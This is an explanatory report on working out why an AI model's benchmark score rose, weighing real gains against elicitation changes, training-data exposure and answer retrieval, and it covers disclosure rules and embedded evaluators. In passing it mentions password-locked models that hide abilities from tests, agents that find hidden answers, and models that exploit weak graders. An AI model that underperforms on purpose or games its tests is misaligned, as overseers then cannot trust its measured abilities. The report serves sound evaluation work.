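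The likelihoods need as much care, especially when a test shows no significant gain. If the held-out test has only 100 questions and the true gain is 10 points, a comparison of two independent samples would miss it about two-thirds of the time, so the likelihood of "no significant gain" under a broad gain would be about 0.7, not 0.1. If that likelihood is 0.75 under elicitation and 0.95 under exposure and retrieval, the two tests would leave the probability of a broad gain unchanged at 50%.

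### Mixed causes and shared faults

Several explanations can be true of one model, but the calculation treats them as mutually exclusive. The evaluator could add a fifth explanation, that ability rose and the model had also seen the test. It might get a prior of 20%, leaving 40% for a broad gain alone, 15% each for elicitation and exposure, and 10% for retrieval. A smaller real gain is easier to miss, so under this combined explanation the held-out result might have a likelihood of 0.4 and the sealed result 0.9.

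After both tests, the mixture has a probability of 27%. The total probability that ability rose broadly is now 41%, up from 18%, and the total for exposure is 68%, up from 57%. The original list included broad improvement and exposure only as competing explanations, although both may have happened.

Where possible, it is better to estimate how many points each cause contributed. For example, Cursor's sealed rerun of SWE-bench Multilingual removed more than half of Claude Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 4.6. Asking only whether the lead remained would miss how much it shrank. Probabilities are more useful for causes that an evaluator can't switch on and off, such as what was in the training data.

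Multiplying likelihoods also assumes that test results are independent of each other once the cause is fixed. If the evaluator ran a second held-out test through the same hosting company and again found no gain, using the same likelihoods would raise the probability of exposure from 57% to 81%. But if the first test missed a real gain because the host served the new model badly, the second would probably miss it for the same reason.

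The evaluator should therefore ask how likely the second failure is, given the first, under each explanation. If that probability is 0.6 under a broad gain, 0.7 under elicitation and 0.9 under the other two, the probability of exposure rises only to 64%. The second test would be more informative if it used a different host and differently written questions.

Omitting an explanation also distorts the probabilities, because they add up to 100% even if the true cause isn't on the list. An exposed model would lose its advantage on a held-out test with a better grader and keep it in a sealed environment. The same is true of a model that exploits a weak grader and of one whose developer trained it very narrowly on similar tasks. Since all three would produce the same results on both tests, the 57% is their combined probability.

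### Which test to run next

The tests differ in cost and in the access they need. Roughly in order, from cheap checks that anyone can do to those that depend on the developer, they are:

| Test | Access needed | Main cost | What it separates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard errors and benchmark version | Published scores | An hour or two | Chance or a changed test from a real difference in results |
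| Scores on related benchmarks | Published scores | An hour or two | A broad gain from one confined to the benchmark |
| Audit of logs | Published logs | An automated judge and checks by hand | Retrieval from exposure |
| Border inputs before and after | Black-box, with earlier answers saved | Less than a cent | A changed model from a changed scaffold |
| Both models in both setups | Black-box, to both models | At least two more benchmark runs | Training from elicitation |
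| Sealed rerun | Black-box, with control of the environment | At least one more run per model | Retrieval from exposure or skill |
| New held-out questions | Black-box, to both models | Writing and checking the questions | Exposure from a broad gain |
| Same practice for both models | Weights or a fine-tuning service | A training run per model | Practice on similar tasks from wider ability |
| Search of the training data | The developer's cooperation | Staff time at the developer | Exposure from practice on similar tasks |

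It makes sense to start with the tests that take the fewest resources, but after that the best choice depends on which explanations are still plausible. If the evaluator in the invented case had started with the sealed rerun and the gain had survived, the probability of a broad gain would have risen only from 50% to 55%. The held-out test lowered it from 50% to 14%. The sealed rerun became more useful afterwards, when the probability of retrieval had risen to 23%.

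Prices also vary more than the table suggests. A single run of GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 can cost tens of thousands of dollars, so a small research group may be unable to afford even one missing combination. A few dozen well-chosen new questions may cost less, but they can reveal only a large difference.

### How sure is sure enough?

The probability that justifies a decision depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. If acting wrongly costs c and wrongly failing to act costs h, acting is the better choice when the probability p satisfies:

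p > c/(c + h)

Suppose a safety evaluator must decide whether to require stronger safeguards before a release, and missing a dangerous ability would be 20 times as bad as an unnecessary precaution. The evaluator should then require the safeguards if the probability of a real gain is above 1/21, or about 5%. In the invented case, a broad gain and an elicitation change have a combined probability of about 40%. The elicitation change counts as a real gain here because someone who wants to misuse the model can copy a better scaffold. Since 40% is above the threshold, the evaluator should treat the gain as real.

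A journalist deciding whether to report that the developer trained on the test might judge a false accusation to be 19 times as bad as leaving a true one unpublished. The journalist would then need a probability of at least 95%, and the current estimate is 57%. Reaching 95% would take a further result about 14 times as probable under exposure as under the other explanations taken together. The safety evaluator and the journalist can therefore consistently adopt opposite working assumptions from the same evidence.

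METR, a safety evaluator, placed the burden of proof on the developer in its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. A staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its sample size and the way it framed its questions. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low. But it objected that the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, and it did not need to prove that they had in order to raise this objection.

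The main argument for presuming a gain is real is that tests can miss abilities, as they did with the password-locked models, and some mistakes can't be undone after release. Retrieval itself can also matter for safety, because an agent that finds hidden answers has shown it can search and exploit weaknesses.

But the presumption also has drawbacks. Evaluators who check many models on many benchmarks will see plenty of false jumps. If each one triggers delays or expensive safeguards, developers may stop taking the warnings seriously, and they would have a reason to publish fewer scores. Evaluators could limit these problems by making the presumption temporary, so that the precautions lapse if a held-out test with enough questions to detect a gain finds none.

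Demanding strong evidence before accusing a developer is fair because copied web pages, good guesses and chance can all make an innocent developer look guilty, and an accusation can damage a company long after someone has corrected it.

The objection to this standard is that the developer holds most of the evidence, so publishing less makes it less likely to be caught. No company in Wan and colleagues' index adequately disclosed the overlap between its training data and its tests. If innocent developers are as silent as guilty ones, a developer's silence should hardly change the odds that it is guilty. Silence would become more informative if most developers began to publish the results of searches for this overlap.

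Critics can also make a smaller claim. Showing that a score overstates how well a model does on new problems takes less evidence than showing that its training data contained the test, and showing that someone put the test there on purpose takes even more. For example, ERNIE's recitations of HumanEval are strong evidence that its training data contained the benchmark, but not that anyone included it deliberately.

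### What disclosure would settle

A developer could answer many of these questions without publishing its training data or methods. It could disclose the prompt, scaffold, number of attempts and token budget for both models, so that outsiders could check for an elicitation change. Full logs would show most retrieval. The developer could also search its training data for the benchmark's items and publish the number of matches, although this can miss paraphrases and translations. It could also say whether the two models share a base model, and report its own experiments on how much each change added to the score.

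Ganhotra wants this kind of information reported with the score. His proposed audit trail would record how people reviewed the benchmark, what they removed, which unstated details its tests require, and how much uncertainty remains. He points out that developers already know about the problem. In a footnote to the launch of Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic said that its memorisation screens had flagged some problems in three versions of SWE-bench, and OpenAI gave a similar warning about SWE-Bench Pro when it launched GPT-5.5.

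Internal benchmarks are even harder to check. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on its own "Expert-SWE" test, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4. According to Ganhotra, the company disclosed nothing about the test's composition or vetting, so outsiders can't look for exposure.

More information doesn't always produce a clear answer. For its study of Anthropic's acceleration, METR received internal data on pretraining, reinforcement learning, training compute and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 staff, as thezvi describes. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain. METR's view of possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detail. Explaining a single jump in a score is easier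 than measuring acceleration, but even the developer may not know which change raised the score if it made ten at once.

### Why developers keep training secret

Developers give two main reasons for withholding information. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some could help malicious actors and some, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic said its redactions to METR's report were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

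Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, defended those redactions on safety grounds too. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drove the speed-up would show others how to go faster.

These are good reasons to keep a new training method secret, but much weaker reasons to withhold the token limit in a benchmark run or the number of test questions found in the training data, since neither would help a competitor much. The case for withholding logs is somewhere in between. Logs can reveal a model's private reasoning, which competitors could use for distillation, and logs from a private benchmark could leak its questions and make it unreliable. Poolside published its logs for Laguna S 2.1, so at least one developer considers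 the risk acceptable.

### What the EU and STREAM ask for

The European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document them since August 2025, and it set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could enforce this requirement. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, offers a voluntary way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

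Signatories to the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice record information such as where their training data came from and how much compute they used, and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. Developers of the most capable models must also send the office a report on their risk evaluations. These records and reports could help a regulator explain a jump in benchmark scores, but most of this information never reaches the public.

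The Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training content. The Commission's template for this summary includes the main datasets and the most heavily used web domains. The summary might reveal that a developer had collected data from GitHub, but not whether that data included a benchmark's solutions. The code does not require developers to explain publicly why a score rose.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a voluntary standard for how developers report evaluations of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. A reviewer gives a report 1 point for each criterion it satisfies, 0.5 for each it partly satisfies and 0 otherwise. Some criteria cover how the developer elicited the model's abilities, so a report that met them would make a change in elicitation much easier to spot.

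*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared the STREAM standard with three reports that leading developers published in spring 2025. The reports predate STREAM, so they provide a baseline but can't show whether developers have followed it since. STREAM also doesn't cover coding or mathematics, where most of the disputed jumps have occurred, though its general approach could be adapted to them.

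### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Developers who won't publish the evidence can show it to an independent evaluator who publishes conclusions. Anthropic pledged in September 2026 to embed such evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Within a week, more than 100 researchers and others had signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories call for evaluators to keep editorial control, to receive pay that doesn't depend on their findings, and to be able to describe their methods and the access they had.

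Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI so far. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported on 15 October that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. It can publish without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, but METR can object to them publicly. Without access to the architecture, METR might be unable to confirm that a gain came from a new network design.

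Other evaluators have less freedom. Anthropic plans three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, need the company's approval to publish. METR's acceleration study was a separate project that began before the pledge. Anthropic could redact anything non-public in the study, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether the findings depended on it.

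On 16 November, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its first four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said assessors would receive some of the resources its own researchers use, including model checkpoints, source code, and training and evaluation data. Each assessor's access depends on its project.

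Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the arrangement but argues that it falls short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. The assessors' terms support this. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its six weeks of access, starting in early December, are not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project, with six people working inside OpenAI for four months. According to Mowshowitz, Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

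In principle, these evaluators could settle some questions that outsiders can't. METR will be able to sample checkpoints from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and read records of the model's attempts in training and tests. From those records, METR could tell whether the model had been trained on a benchmark's tasks. But OpenAI has asked its first assessors to study alignment, monitoring and safeguards, and none of the announced projects is meant to explain why a benchmark score rose.
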